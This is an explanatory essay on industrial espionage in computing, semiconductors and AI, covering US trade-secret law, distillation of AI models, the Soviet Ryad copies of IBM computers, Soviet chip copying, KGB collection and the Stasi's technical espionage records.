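# Industrial espionage in computing and semiconductors, and what it shows about how AI research spreads to rivals

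## What is industrial espionage, and how can we tell whether it sped up a rival?

Industrial espionage is obtaining another organisation's secret technical or commercial information by theft, deception or breach of duty. The information is usually a trade secret, which means that it is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The people who take it include employees who carry files to a new job, hackers, and intelligence officers who recruit someone inside a company. Computers and semiconductors have been common targets since the 1960s, and artificial intelligence became one in the 2020s.

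The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), which then coordinated the US government's work against foreign spies, used "economic espionage" for theft of trade secrets that benefits a foreign government and "industrial espionage" for other theft of trade secrets. Button, a fraud researcher at the University of Portsmouth, defines the terms in much the same way. In ordinary use, "industrial espionage" covers both.

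Evidence that a theft happened does not show that it helped the buyer. The buyer may be unable to use the stolen plans, or its own engineers might have matched them a month later.

### How know-how reaches a rival

Diffusion is the spread of know-how from its originator to others by any route, legal or not, and espionage accounts for only part of it.

Theft by insiders is the classic form of industrial espionage. Dongfan Chung, an engineer who worked on the space shuttle and the B-1 bomber, had 250,000 pages of sensitive documents in his house when the police arrested him. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive calculated that the pages would nearly fill four filing cabinets, but that the same text would fit on one cheap CD. Prosecutors charged Chung with possessing the documents to benefit China and with acting as an unregistered agent. They did not charge him with handing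 anything over, so we can't tell from his 15-year sentence how much information reached China. Hackers can copy the same kinds of files from outside, and they are harder to identify because they share tools and work through computers in third countries.

Hiring is harder to classify. An engineer who changes employers may lawfully use everything learned through years of practice, including tacit knowledge, the skill that nobody can fully write down, but must leave the files behind. Under US law, a court that restrains a former employee may not forbid the new job. It must base any conditions on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows", according to the statute as reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

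In a covert purchase, a front company buys a machine or chip that export law bars the real user from having. This is smuggling, and it need not involve any secrets. Reverse engineering means studying a product to work out how it was made, and an honest buyer may do it. A licence transfers know-how for a fee, often with training included. Publication gives know-how away through papers, patents, conference talks and open-source code. The newest route is distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

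Rivals probably gain more know-how through lawful routes than through theft. Hannas and Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged in 2019 that the main practices by which AI know-how reaches China are not illegal, though many go unmonitored. Hannas's 2023 testimony to Congress, *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*, sorted the routes into legal, illegal and "extralegal", meaning transfers whose legality nobody can determine because nobody is looking. The testimony mistakenly lists reverse engineering as illegal. Trade secret law allows it, although it can still infringe a patent or break a contract. A single transfer can combine several routes. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes technology transfer "disguised as collaboration" alongside hacking and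 insider theft.

### Trade secret theft and economic espionage in US law

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes that cover the same acts: stealing a trade secret, copying or sending it without authorisation, receiving it knowing it was stolen, and attempting or conspiring to do any of these. The crimes differ in what the prosecutor must prove the accused intended or knew.

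Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) requires that the accused meant to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Economic espionage (section 1831) requires that the accused intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, "foreign instrumentality" or foreign agent. It does not require intent or knowledge that the owner would be injured, a contrast that *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (Doyle, 2014) drew for Congress. A company counts as a foreign instrumentality only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or otherwise dominates it. Individuals face up to 10 years in prison for theft and up to 15 for espionage.

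To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the person meant or knew that a foreign government would benefit. In the 2006 case of Fei Ye and Ming Zhong, a purely private customer in China would not have been enough. According to a list kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the two men took secrets from American technology firms to build microprocessors, and their company was to share its profits with the city of Hangzhou and the province of Zhejiang. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reported that a federal judge acquitted Linwei Ding of that charge in August 2026 for lack of proof that he meant or knew that China's government would benefit. His convictions for theft stood.

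Neither crime requires that a rival gained anything, and because attempts count, a jury can convict a person whose files never left the country. The statute comes closest to measuring the copier's gain in its penalties. An organisation's maximum fine can rise to three times the secret's value to it, including the research and design costs it avoided. Owners who sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 can claim the taker's unjust enrichment on top of their own losses.

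Distillation fits these laws badly. The distiller sends questions to a model and keeps the answers, without accessing the developer's internal files. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that this is hardly ever theft of a trade secret, because the developer sells ordinary outputs to anyone with an account, so they are not secret. The closest precedent for the opposite view is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court let a claim proceed over the mass scraping of insurance quotes that the public could look up online. But that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code.

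Lawyers on the other side answer that the secret lies in the model as a whole. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* sets out the theory that the owner has chosen to withhold what the model learned and allow only controlled access to it, so distillation is more like extraction than like taking apart a product one has bought. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* adds that fake accounts and disguised traffic already count as "improper means". That second argument seems insufficient on its own. The statute lists misrepresentation among improper means, but someone who lies to obtain information has taken a trade secret only if the information was one.

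The answer may depend on whether distillers can obtain a model's full nonpublic chains of reasoning. Sokhansanj conceded in July 2026 that this would change the case, but saw no evidence of it. Two months later, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that Chinese companies were using techniques to extract such reasoning. Economic espionage would be even harder to prove. The agencies write that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", but a government's awareness of an act doesn't by itself show that the act was intended to benefit that government.

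Courts have yet to settle the question. A suit filed in February 2025, described in Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025), accused a Canadian company of using crafted prompts to extract trade secrets from a medical AI system. Sokhansanj expects computer-fraud law to work better against people who use false identities to get around a ban, though since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, an ordinary breach of a website's terms has generally not been enough to violate that law. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* on a bill in Congress that would have the government draw up guidance on such attacks.

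### What there is to copy

A chip starts as a design that specifies where every transistor and wire goes. A factory makes the chip by following a process recipe, which sets out the manufacturing steps in order, with their settings and materials. An advanced chip takes several hundred steps. Specialised suppliers build the machines that carry out these steps, and the machines also contain secrets. CSIS lists a 2012 case in which employees of one such supplier took secrets about the high-volume manufacture of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips.

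The recipe matters so much because small losses at each step compound. If a process has 500 steps and each spoils one chip in a thousand, the share of chips that work, called the yield, is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 percent. If each step spoils five in a thousand, the yield falls to about 8 percent. A rival who cuts open a finished chip can see its layout, but not most of the temperatures, gas flows and timings used to make it.

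In AI the central object is a file of weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that make up a large language model. The weights start out random. During training the model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An algorithm then measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Over trillions of tokens the model learns grammar, facts and ways of solving problems. Developers then train it further on worked examples and on tasks whose answers can be scored. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in all these stages. For the first stage, usually the longest, a common rule of thumb estimates it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, because each token takes about two operations per weight for the prediction and four for the correction. A model with 100 billion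 weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or ten weeks on a cluster that performs 10¹⁸ useful operations a second.

The finished weights of that model, at two bytes each, would fill 200 gigabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. A thief with suitable software and hardware could run the model at once, without the ten weeks or the failed experiments before them. But the thief would not learn how to train the next model from the weights alone, and would want the data as well as the training methods, which raise compute efficiency (the performance a developer gets from a given amount of training compute). Large developers also have secrets in the chips, networks and software that keep thousands of processors working on one training run.

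### Speed-up and lag

Speed-up is how much sooner a rival reached some level of technology than it would have without the copied material. Lag is how long after the leader the rival reached that level. We can calculate lag from recorded dates, but we have to estimate speed-up because we can't observe when the rival would have reached that level without copying.

Suppose a leader ships a new kind of processor, level A, in year 4. A rival obtains the plans and ships a copy in year 5; without them, it would have shipped in year 7. The leader ships a better processor, level B, in year 6. The rival doesn't obtain the plans for this one and reaches level B in year 9, helped a little by what it learned from copying level A.

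| | Leader | Rival, with the stolen plans | Rival, without them | Speed-up | Actual lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | year 4 | year 5 | year 7 | 2 years | 1 year |
| Level B | year 6 | year 9 | year 10 | 1 year | 3 years |

The theft got the rival to level A two years sooner than it would have otherwise, but the rival's lag still tripled between A and B. Judging by the lag alone, someone would conclude that the theft had failed, and judging by the processor of year 5 alone, they might conclude that the rival had almost caught up. The speed-up can even be negative if a rival drops a promising project of its own to copy.

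To estimate when a rival would have succeeded without the stolen material, an investigator can look at how far the rival's own project had got before the material arrived, or at a similar rival that received nothing. With enough cases, the investigator can use statistics instead. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that without its spying on Western industry, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. This is a counterfactual estimate, but it measures the effect in productivity rather than years.

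### Why the known cases mislead

The most successful espionage may never be discovered. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive found that many victims learn of a theft only years later, and that those who do learn of it often stay silent to protect their reputation or their business in the country concerned. Public cases therefore include many failures. Hanjuan Jin, who is on the CSIS list, was stopped while trying to leave the United States with more than 1,000 Motorola documents, and may have delivered little. Averaging the public cases would probably understate the value of a successful theft. Famous cases overstate it, because people remember the thefts that a rival's product later seemed to confirm.

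Counts of cases have a similar weakness. CSIS found 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000, but calls its list incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like". The rise after 2009 may reflect more spying, or more willingness to report it and to name China. We also can't learn much about the technology from the end of a prosecution. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned firm accused of seeking DuPont's method for making a white pigment. Much of the fight had been over whether the government had validly served its summonses, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

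Large estimates also benefit the people who publish them. A company that sues wants damages, one that lobbies wants protection, and an agency that warns of a threat may want money and powers to meet it. The accused have just as much reason to deny everything. Academic estimates of the yearly cost of economic espionage to the United States ran from $2 billion to $400 billion or more, a range that the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive called meaningless. The estimates vary partly because some victims add up what they spent on the research and others project lost profits. Both methods measure the owner's loss, which may differ greatly from what the taker saved. NSA, CISA and FBI state that distillation brings "significantly shorter AI development timelines", but they give no number of months in their executive summary.

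The hardest problem is separating the effects of theft from those of the copier's own legitimate work. Hannas estimates that China's network for collecting open scientific literature employs more than 100,000 people, and a Chinese firm that improves after a theft has usually also been reading, hiring and experimenting. Dates can rule out some explanations. The three agencies name GPT-5 among the models whose outputs DeepSeek used to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after the first version of R1, so its outputs could only have helped with later versions.

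## What did the Soviet bloc gain by copying Western computers and chips?

The Soviet bloc's largest copying project was Ryad ("row" or "series"), a family of general-purpose computers that engineers in six countries modelled on those of IBM, the American company that dominated the world market. Its official name was ES EVM, the Unified System of electronic computers. CIA analysts followed the project at the time, and two of its leaders, Victor Przhijalkovskiy and V.K. Levin, later wrote histories of it. We can use the dates they give to calculate how far Ryad lagged behind IBM. It is harder to estimate how much copying sped up the bloc's progress, because planners moved almost the whole civilian industry to IBM's design and left little to compare it with.

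### Soviet computing before Ryad

Soviet engineers began with their own designs. Anne Fitzpatrick writes in her introduction to Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010) that historians in Russia and the West consider the early machines of Sergei Lebedev and his colleagues original. She adds that Soviet computers of the 1950s and 1960s were often more efficient at heavy calculation than Western ones. Lebedev's BESM-6, which a state commission accepted in 1967, was among the fastest computers in Europe.

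According to Przhijalkovskiy's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, from the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, 26 institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and components in the mid-1960s, and more than thirty plants were making them. Most of these machines suited scientists, and few could share programs. The BESM-6 handled text in six-bit units, while the Minsk-32, a common data-processing machine, used seven-bit units. Users also altered their computers, so a program written on one might not run on another of the same model. Factories supplied little software, and users had to write much of their own.

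The United States was furthest ahead in ordinary data processing. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) estimated that the Soviet Union produced about 1,300 digital computers in 1972, against more than 20,000 in the United States. A Minsk-32 performed about 25,000 operations a second and ran for 20 hours on average before it failed, while comparable American machines could run for several hundred hours. Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, the mathematician who chaired the government's commission on computing, told officials in 1969 that the Soviet Union had about as much software as the United States had in 1960.

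### Why planners chose IBM's design

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs because they shared an architecture. An architecture is the set of instructions, data formats and connections that programmers rely on, regardless of the circuits used. A company can take an architecture from published manuals and design its own circuits for it, as RCA did in the United States. ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany built machines under licence from RCA.

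Soviet planners asked for a Soviet family of compatible computers in 1966. Lebedev's institute, their first choice to lead the work, submitted a report that doubted the value of compatibility, and the ministry gave the project to another team. On 27 January 1967, a commission under Dorodnitsyn recommended the IBM System/360 architecture so that Soviet users could run its existing software. Researchers at the Institute of Applied Mathematics also found that programs for the 360 needed only a third to two-thirds as much memory as similar programs on the BESM-6.

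The choice came up again in 1969. Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural computers and now ran Ryad's software work, proposed switching to the British and West German machines, whose makers were willing to help. The British company, ICL, was already a supplier, and Holland (1970), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 9*, reported that it had sold the Soviet Union four large systems for nearly $5.7 million. That December, a meeting led by the minister of the radio industry decided to keep IBM's design, and Rameev left the project.

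Levin, who had led the pilot study, gives two reasons in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers*. The government did not find the foreign currency for a British or German licence in time, and only IBM's machines came with enough documentation. Licensing from IBM was not an option. According to the Russian author M.B. Kuzminskiy, Soviet enterprises failed to reach an agreement with IBM over its operating system in 1967. CIA analysts later judged that avoiding risk mattered most to the planners, even more than the large stock of IBM software.

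### Manuals, purchases and spying

Much of what the designers needed was openly available. Levin recalls translated manuals on IBM programming in ordinary Soviet bookshops. IBM supplied much of its software information freely, and Soviet institutions that legally owned IBM systems could take part in SHARE, a group in which IBM's customers exchanged programs. Western governments also allowed the export of some IBM 360s to Eastern Europe. Levin writes in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that Soviet programmers went to East Germany in 1970 to work on an IBM computer. In 1971, the Moscow institute that led the project started up its own 360, a licensed second-hand machine.

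The bloc also bought factory equipment. By 1973 the Soviet Union had paid about $2 million, mostly to American firms, for several dozen machines that etch circuit boards, and had reportedly bought two complete circuit-board plants from France. Przhijalkovskiy describes a later plant in Minsk, built with a French company for $55 million, that made a million eight-layer boards a year and supplied the whole programme.

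Accounts differ on whether the designers had secretly acquired IBM 360s to work from. In 1973 the CIA thought such machines might have helped them. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) stated as fact that the Soviet Union began to copy IBM after it secretly obtained an unknown number of 360s in the mid to late 1960s. Time magazine reported at about the same time that KGB agents had "evidently" taken one from West Germany. Neither report cited evidence. Przhijalkovskiy writes that his colleagues achieved compatibility without proper documentation or working 360s. He had reason to play down theft, and the CIA may have had sources it could not print. Both accounts could be true, because a different Soviet ministry was adapting 360 software for its own computers by 1968 and may have had the machines.

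The CIA's 1977 assessment uses "illegal" for anything obtained in breach of COCOM, the Western embargo on strategic exports, so the term includes smuggled factory equipment that contained no stolen secrets.

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concluded that IBM's technical information, both public and proprietary, had helped the designers more than acquiring IBM's hardware had. This makes sense because the Soviet machines used different circuits. IBM built the 360 from hybrid circuits, in which tiny separate components sit on a common base. Soviet designers used monolithic chips, which have all their components in one piece of silicon, so detailed IBM circuit plans were of little use to them. IBM's microcode was almost useless too, because this lowest layer of software breaks each instruction into steps timed to suit particular circuits. The CIA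 had some evidence that Soviet engineers tried to use it in the ES-1020, an early Ryad model, and that the first machines failed as a result. But engineers can learn an architecture from documents and build it with different circuits.

The CIA did not say how much of the benefit came from proprietary information and how much from public information, so we can't tell from its finding what the spies contributed.

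East Germany tried the most literal copying. Its engineers secretly obtained an IBM computer or its main parts, took them apart, and measured and analysed the pieces. The CIA estimated that they needed at least 7,000 person-years of scientific and engineering work to reach production prototypes of their model, the ES-1040. It became the most reliable of the early Ryads and ran an IBM operating system unmodified. But Western specialists who examined one of its circuit boards could not match it to any Western board, and part of its logic also seemed original.

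### Deliveries and performance

The Soviet Union shared out the work on the Ryad computers in 1968 and 1969. Teams in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow designed the ES-1020, ES-1030 and ES-1050. East Germany took the ES-1040, and Hungary the small ES-1010, which it adapted from a French design under licence. Bulgaria built ES-1020s and specialised in disk and tape drives. Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary joined reluctantly because they already had licences to make Western-style computers that could not run Ryad programs.

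The planners wanted series production to begin in 1970. The ES-1020 passed its tests in 1971, and according to the CIA, series production started in late 1972. The 1973 and 1977 assessments put the programme about three years behind schedule. IBM had taken a little over three years from choosing a compatible family to delivering the first 360s in 1965. The Soviet engineers took nearly six years from the decision of January 1967 to series production. They could read IBM's manuals but had to develop chips, circuit boards and disk drives at the same time.

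The first machines were also slower than planned, and most had a quarter of the intended memory. The CIA compared the design goals of four models with what users received:

| Model | Speed planned (thousand operations a second) | Speed achieved | Memory planned (thousand characters) | Typical memory installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010 | 10 | 5–7 | 64 | 16 |
| ES-1020 | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
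| ES-1030 | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040 | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

The ES-1050, the fastest of the first series, had the worst problems. Its designers chose twelve-layer circuit boards, which Western engineers had praised in print but then largely abandoned because so many were defective. American firms rarely used more than four layers for similar boards. The CIA thought the Soviet team might not have noticed that Western engineers had changed their minds. Some ES-1050s barely worked or did not work at all for long periods after installation.

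In 1971 a Soviet planning official spoke of building 12,000 to 15,000 third-generation computers between 1971 and 1975. The CIA estimated that the bloc built about 1,700. Even that was probably too high, because the CIA credited Soviet plants alone with 1,370, while the production table that Przhijalkovskiy later published shows 1,025 for the Soviet Union and Bulgaria together. Soviet officials also spoke of 35,000 Ryads by 1980. The Soviet Union and Bulgaria had built 6,220 by then, and built 16,919 over the whole life of the programme.

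This was still a large increase on the previous generation, which included 3,906 Minsk computers and 454 BESM-6s. But Ryads were expensive. In 1973 an ES-1030 cost about 900,000 roubles, nearly three times as much as a Minsk-32, and the CIA doubted that it would do enough extra work to justify the price. Dorodnitsyn had put the cost of developing the whole family at 10 billion roubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, while IBM spent an estimated $5 billion on the 360. The official rate makes that comparison unreliable, but it is hard to argue from these figures that copying was cheap.

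The Ministry of Defence bought no more than about a fifth of the computers, but it required them to withstand shocks of 15 times the force of gravity, which made them heavier and more expensive.

### Did the lag grow as the CIA expected?

In 1980 the CIA estimated that the bloc had been about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. It expected the lag to grow, leaving Soviet users in the late 1980s with machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. In 1977, other CIA analysts had put the gap at roughly ten years. The seven-year estimate fits the delivery dates better, because IBM shipped its first 360s in 1965 and series production of the ES-1020 began seven years later.

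For a few more years, the best Soviet machines stayed about that far behind. IBM's next family, the System/370, appeared in 1970 and 1971, and Soviet engineers finished their first counterparts, the ES-1035 and ES-1060, in 1977. Their ES-1066 of 1984 performed 5.5 million operations a second, roughly the speed of IBM's 3033 of 1977. Such comparisons are rough because measured speed depends on the mix of instructions in the test. A later Soviet model scored 15 million operations a second on one standard mix and 4.5 million on another that represented economic calculations.

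The gap then widened. Amdahl and Fujitsu, which made IBM-compatible computers, had used large-scale logic chips since the mid-1970s. The first Soviet computer with comparable chips, the ES-1087, appeared in 1988, and the plant in Penza that was supposed to make it refused, saying it lacked the money and equipment. IBM introduced an extended version of its architecture in the early 1980s. The Soviet counterpart, which implemented only part of it, passed its tests in 1995, four years after the Soviet Union dissolved, and its makers completed only one machine.

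The machines people used were even older. About two-thirds of the Ryads built between 1986 and 1990 were ES-1036s and ES-1046s, which ran at 0.4 and 1.3 million operations a second. IBM's 370/158, introduced in 1972, ran at close to one million. The CIA's forecast was therefore about right for the typical new Soviet machine, though too pessimistic about the fastest. Przhijalkovskiy, who ran the programme from 1977 and had reason to defend it, agrees that the gap grew.

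He mostly blames the chips. Some of the later delay had other causes, including the break-up of the planning system and the reorganisation of the ministry's institutes, which affected other machines as well as the IBM-compatible ones.

The bloc meanwhile copied smaller computers. One was the SM-4, a copy of the PDP-11 minicomputer from the American firm DEC. TechRadar's *Secrets of Communist computing* describes it as close enough to the original to run the Unix operating system. Copies of IBM's personal computer followed in 1986, five years after the original. The Soviet government had ordered about a million, but the Minsk factory that did most of the early work had made 115,780 by 1997.

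### Copying chips

Two American engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, also played a part in the history of Soviet chips. They had passed documents on American military electronics to Soviet intelligence in the 1940s. They fled in 1950 and later led a design bureau in Leningrad under the names Iosif Berg and Filipp Staros. In 1962 they showed a small computer to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and pressed him to build a national centre for microelectronics. The government founded it that year at Zelenograd, a new town outside Moscow, and Sarant became one of its deputy directors. He lost the post after Khrushchev fell from power in 1964.

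Steven Usdin's biography of Barr and Sarant, *Engineering Communism* (2005), credits them with founding the Soviet Silicon Valley. Others give more of the credit to Alexander Shokin, who ran the electronics industry and controlled its money. In either case, Barr and Sarant contributed American engineering training and a conviction that electronics would get much smaller, rather than a stolen design. They had left the United States eight years before anyone there built an integrated circuit, so they could not have brought its secrets.

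The Soviets got the secrets of particular chips in other ways. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller describes how a Soviet engineer returned from studying in Pennsylvania with one of the first integrated circuits from Texas Instruments, and how Shokin ordered an exact copy within three months. Another Soviet engineer, Yuri Osokin in Riga, had made an integrated circuit of his own by 1962, but Shokin still made copying the normal practice.

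The CIA could see the results of this copying in the Ryad computers. Their main logic chips, the 155 series, fitted the same sockets as the 7400 series from Texas Instruments, and the first Soviet circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones. (The CIA dated the 7400 series to 1961–62, but Texas Instruments introduced it in the mid-1960s.) Later versions of the Soviet chips had an extra transistor, probably because of limits in Soviet manufacturing. A transistor that is driven fully on stores charge, which makes it slow to switch off. American factories solved this by diffusing gold into exactly the parts of the chip that needed it, which requires precise control. Soviet factories seem to have lacked that control, so their engineers changed the circuit instead. The CIA inferred from this that Soviet skill in these manufacturing steps was five to seven years behind that of the United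 States.

Soviet engineers could copy the circuit from a finished chip, but they could not tell from it how the chip was made. Few of the chips they produced worked, and the military took the best ones. The chemical industry could not supply plastic of consistent quality for the cases, which made the finished parts unreliable. Computers also took a long time to design. The ES-1020 used eight types of chip, and by the time factories began making it, twenty newer and denser types were available that it could not use.

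A Polish computer shows how much the chips mattered. In 1974 engineers in Wrocław finished the ES-1032, which had the same architecture as the Soviet models but used genuine chips from Texas Instruments. Two years later the Soviet ES-1033 came out with Soviet chips:

| | ES-1032 (Poland) | ES-1033 (Soviet Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Development finished | 1974 | 1976 |
| Operations a second | 180,000 | 200,000 |
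| Cabinets for processor, memory and channels | 1 | 3 |
| Power supply (kilovolt-amperes) | 23 | 40 |
| Floor space (square metres) | 80 | 120 |

The comparison is imperfect because the Polish team also used better circuit boards and semiconductor memory. But Przhijalkovskiy, whose own programme did worse in the comparison, thought the components explained the difference. He complained that Soviet officials kept arguing about architecture when they should have worried about how to make chips. The Ministry of Defence and the military industry forbade foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent, so Soviet designers could not simply follow the Polish example.

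### How Moscow set targets for its spies

By the 1970s the Soviet government had a formal annual process for choosing which foreign technology to target. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, its Russian initials) coordinated the arms industry. Ministries that built weapons, aircraft and electronics sent it lists of the foreign documents and equipment they wanted. The commission approved and funded the requests, then assigned them to collectors, including the KGB, military intelligence, the State Committee for Science and Technology and the Academy of Sciences. Within the KGB, Directorate T handled scientific and technical collection, and its officers abroad made up Line X. The collectors sent what they obtained to the ministries, which reported how much it had saved them.

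Western governments learned the details from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in Directorate T who gave French intelligence some 4,000 documents in 1981 and 1982. The French gave him the code name Farewell. The documents contained the shopping lists, the collectors' results and the names of more than 200 Line X officers. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981, and in 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet officials.

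Vetrov's material was probably the source for much of *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, an assessment by the CIA and other agencies that the US government published in September 1985. It estimated that Soviet collectors received about 3,500 requests a year and filled roughly a third of them. The best-known saving came from documents on the American F-18 fighter, which supposedly spared the Soviet aviation and radar industries five years of development and 35 million roubles. Two arms ministries together claimed to have saved almost half a billion roubles between 1976 and 1980, which the CIA equated to about $800 million of American research.

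These estimates come from the Soviet ministries that had asked for the material, and a ministry that reported large savings could expect the spies to take its next list of requests seriously. The American officials who published the estimates were arguing for tighter export controls, so they had no reason to lower them. The five years may be a fair guess by engineers who knew their own project well. But the figure covers only the research avoided, and a ministry could save years of research and still have to wait for a factory that could make the part.

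Stolen material also became less reliable once the West knew what Moscow wanted. Gus Weiss, who worked on the National Security Council staff, later wrote that the CIA had used Vetrov's lists to plant faulty chips and misleading designs. Thomas Reed, a former colleague of Weiss, claimed in *At the Abyss* (2004) that sabotaged software had blown up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, but nobody has confirmed the explosion.

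At least one senior Soviet officer thought the gap remained despite all this collecting. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, told the American journalist and former official Leslie Gelb that Soviet troop numbers meant little because the country could not match the quality of American arms. Leese (2023), an article on the Cold War computer race, relies on Gelb's recollection of the conversation nine years later.

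### What the bloc gained and what it gave up

The main benefit of copying IBM was access to software. By the late 1970s about 85 percent of general-purpose computers in the West used IBM's architecture, and Soviet planners valued the programs written for it at $200 billion. Soviet users could adapt many of these, especially programs in standard languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL. A common architecture also let them keep their own programs when they changed machines, which they had rarely been able to do before. The compatibility remained useful after the Soviet Union collapsed. When production of the Ryads, the bloc's IBM copies, ended, about 1,500 users replaced theirs with second-hand IBM 4381s.

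Copying saved less time than the planners had hoped. Western experts cited by the CIA in 1980 judged that the bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Small differences between the machines caused many faults. Young programmers hated the tedious work of translating someone else's code, and few had experience integrating and testing large systems. The commands stayed in English, so some operators worked with a dictionary beside them. Even after the systems had been duplicated, many IBM programs needed more memory or disk space than a Ryad computer had. Still, a Soviet team starting from scratch in 1967, with software at the American level of 1960, might well have needed longer than IBM did.

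Critics think that copying undermined the Soviet Union's own computer science. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969 that the decision to copy the IBM 360 was the greatest American victory in the Cold War. He repeated the remark in a 2001 interview, published as *An Interview With Edsger W. Dijkstra* (Frana and Misa, 2010). But Dijkstra had not studied Soviet factories, and he was talking at least as much about IBM as about Moscow. He thought the 360 had serious design flaws and called the week he spent studying its specifications the darkest of his professional life.

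Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, have a better basis for their criticism because they used declassified Soviet archives. They conclude that the authorities ignored leading scientists' alternative proposals, and that rivalry between ministries and a failure to grasp the importance of computers influenced the decision. Przhijalkovskiy, however, recalls that nobody on the 1967 commission proposed an alternative. The two accounts may refer to different stages. Lebedev, Rameev and others certainly argued for something else, but by 1969 Rameev's alternative was another Western architecture, which Levin considered very similar to IBM's.

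Factories went on making the BESM-6 until 1983, and Lebedev's institute continued with a series of supercomputers called Elbrus, so it is also an exaggeration to say that Ryad killed the BESM line. The Ural and Minsk families did end, and those were the domestic lines that had served, or might have served, ordinary users. Lebedev saw little use in making small and large machines run the same programs, so his institute was unlikely to produce a home-grown rival to the 360.

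The stronger objection to copying is that once Soviet users had invested in IBM-compatible programs, designers had to follow whatever IBM did next, and could start only after IBM had announced it. The CIA noted this in 1980 and added that IBM was moving parts of its operating system into proprietary microcode, which outsiders would have to steal to stay compatible. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a history of Soviet computing, describes the choice as one between two ways of staying behind the West. In its account, Soviet designers had come close to the Western state of the art with the BESM-6 but had not passed it, so the planners gave up trying.

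It is unclear whether the bloc would have done better without copying. A Soviet family with its own architecture would have needed the same chips, disk drives and circuit boards, which held Ryad back more than any feature of its design. Such a family might still have run well on them, as the BESM-6 did on its transistors. The R-500, the pilot design that became the ES-1050, was meant to match the BESM-6's speed, but fell slightly short six years after the BESM-6 was accepted. However, a family with its own architecture would have had no foreign programs to run, and Soviet industry had never supplied much software of its own. A British or West German licence might have brought engineers and training as well as documents. Poland took that route with its ODRA computers and preferred them to Ryads.

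The evidence suggests that copying gave Soviet users a working body of business software sooner than they would otherwise have had it, but did little for the speed or reliability of the machines. It does not show how many years copying saved, or what Rameev's or Lebedev's engineers would have built with the money and people that went to Ryad. We also cannot separate the effect of theft from that of other sources, because the same designers used bookshop manuals, licensed computers, purchased factories and stolen documents at once. East Germany is the only case where surviving intelligence records allow a statistical estimate of what the spying itself was worth.

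## How much did espionage raise East Germany's productivity?

Espionage raised the productivity of East German industry, but it remained far below West Germany's. The main evidence comes from two economists, Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, who matched intelligence records to production figures for 16 industries. In 2020 they published an estimate that the ratio of East to West German total factor productivity (TFP) would have been 13.3 percent lower without the spying. TFP is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. From the late 1970s the East German state spent billions on microelectronics, using smuggled equipment and secretly purchased designs, but never managed to make advanced memory chips at a reasonable cost.

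### What the Stasi recorded

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, spied abroad through its foreign branch, the HVA. By the end of 1988 about 260 of the HVA's full-time staff worked on science and technology. Their informants in the West were mostly engineers and other employees with science degrees, often in middle-ranking jobs. The HVA recorded their deliveries in an electronic database, SIRA, which survived the collapse of the regime by luck. Glitz and Meyersson used its scientific and technical part, which lists 189,725 documents and physical samples, such as chips, from 1968 to 1989. The median informant delivered only four items, while the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington under the code name Froebel, delivered 5,344.

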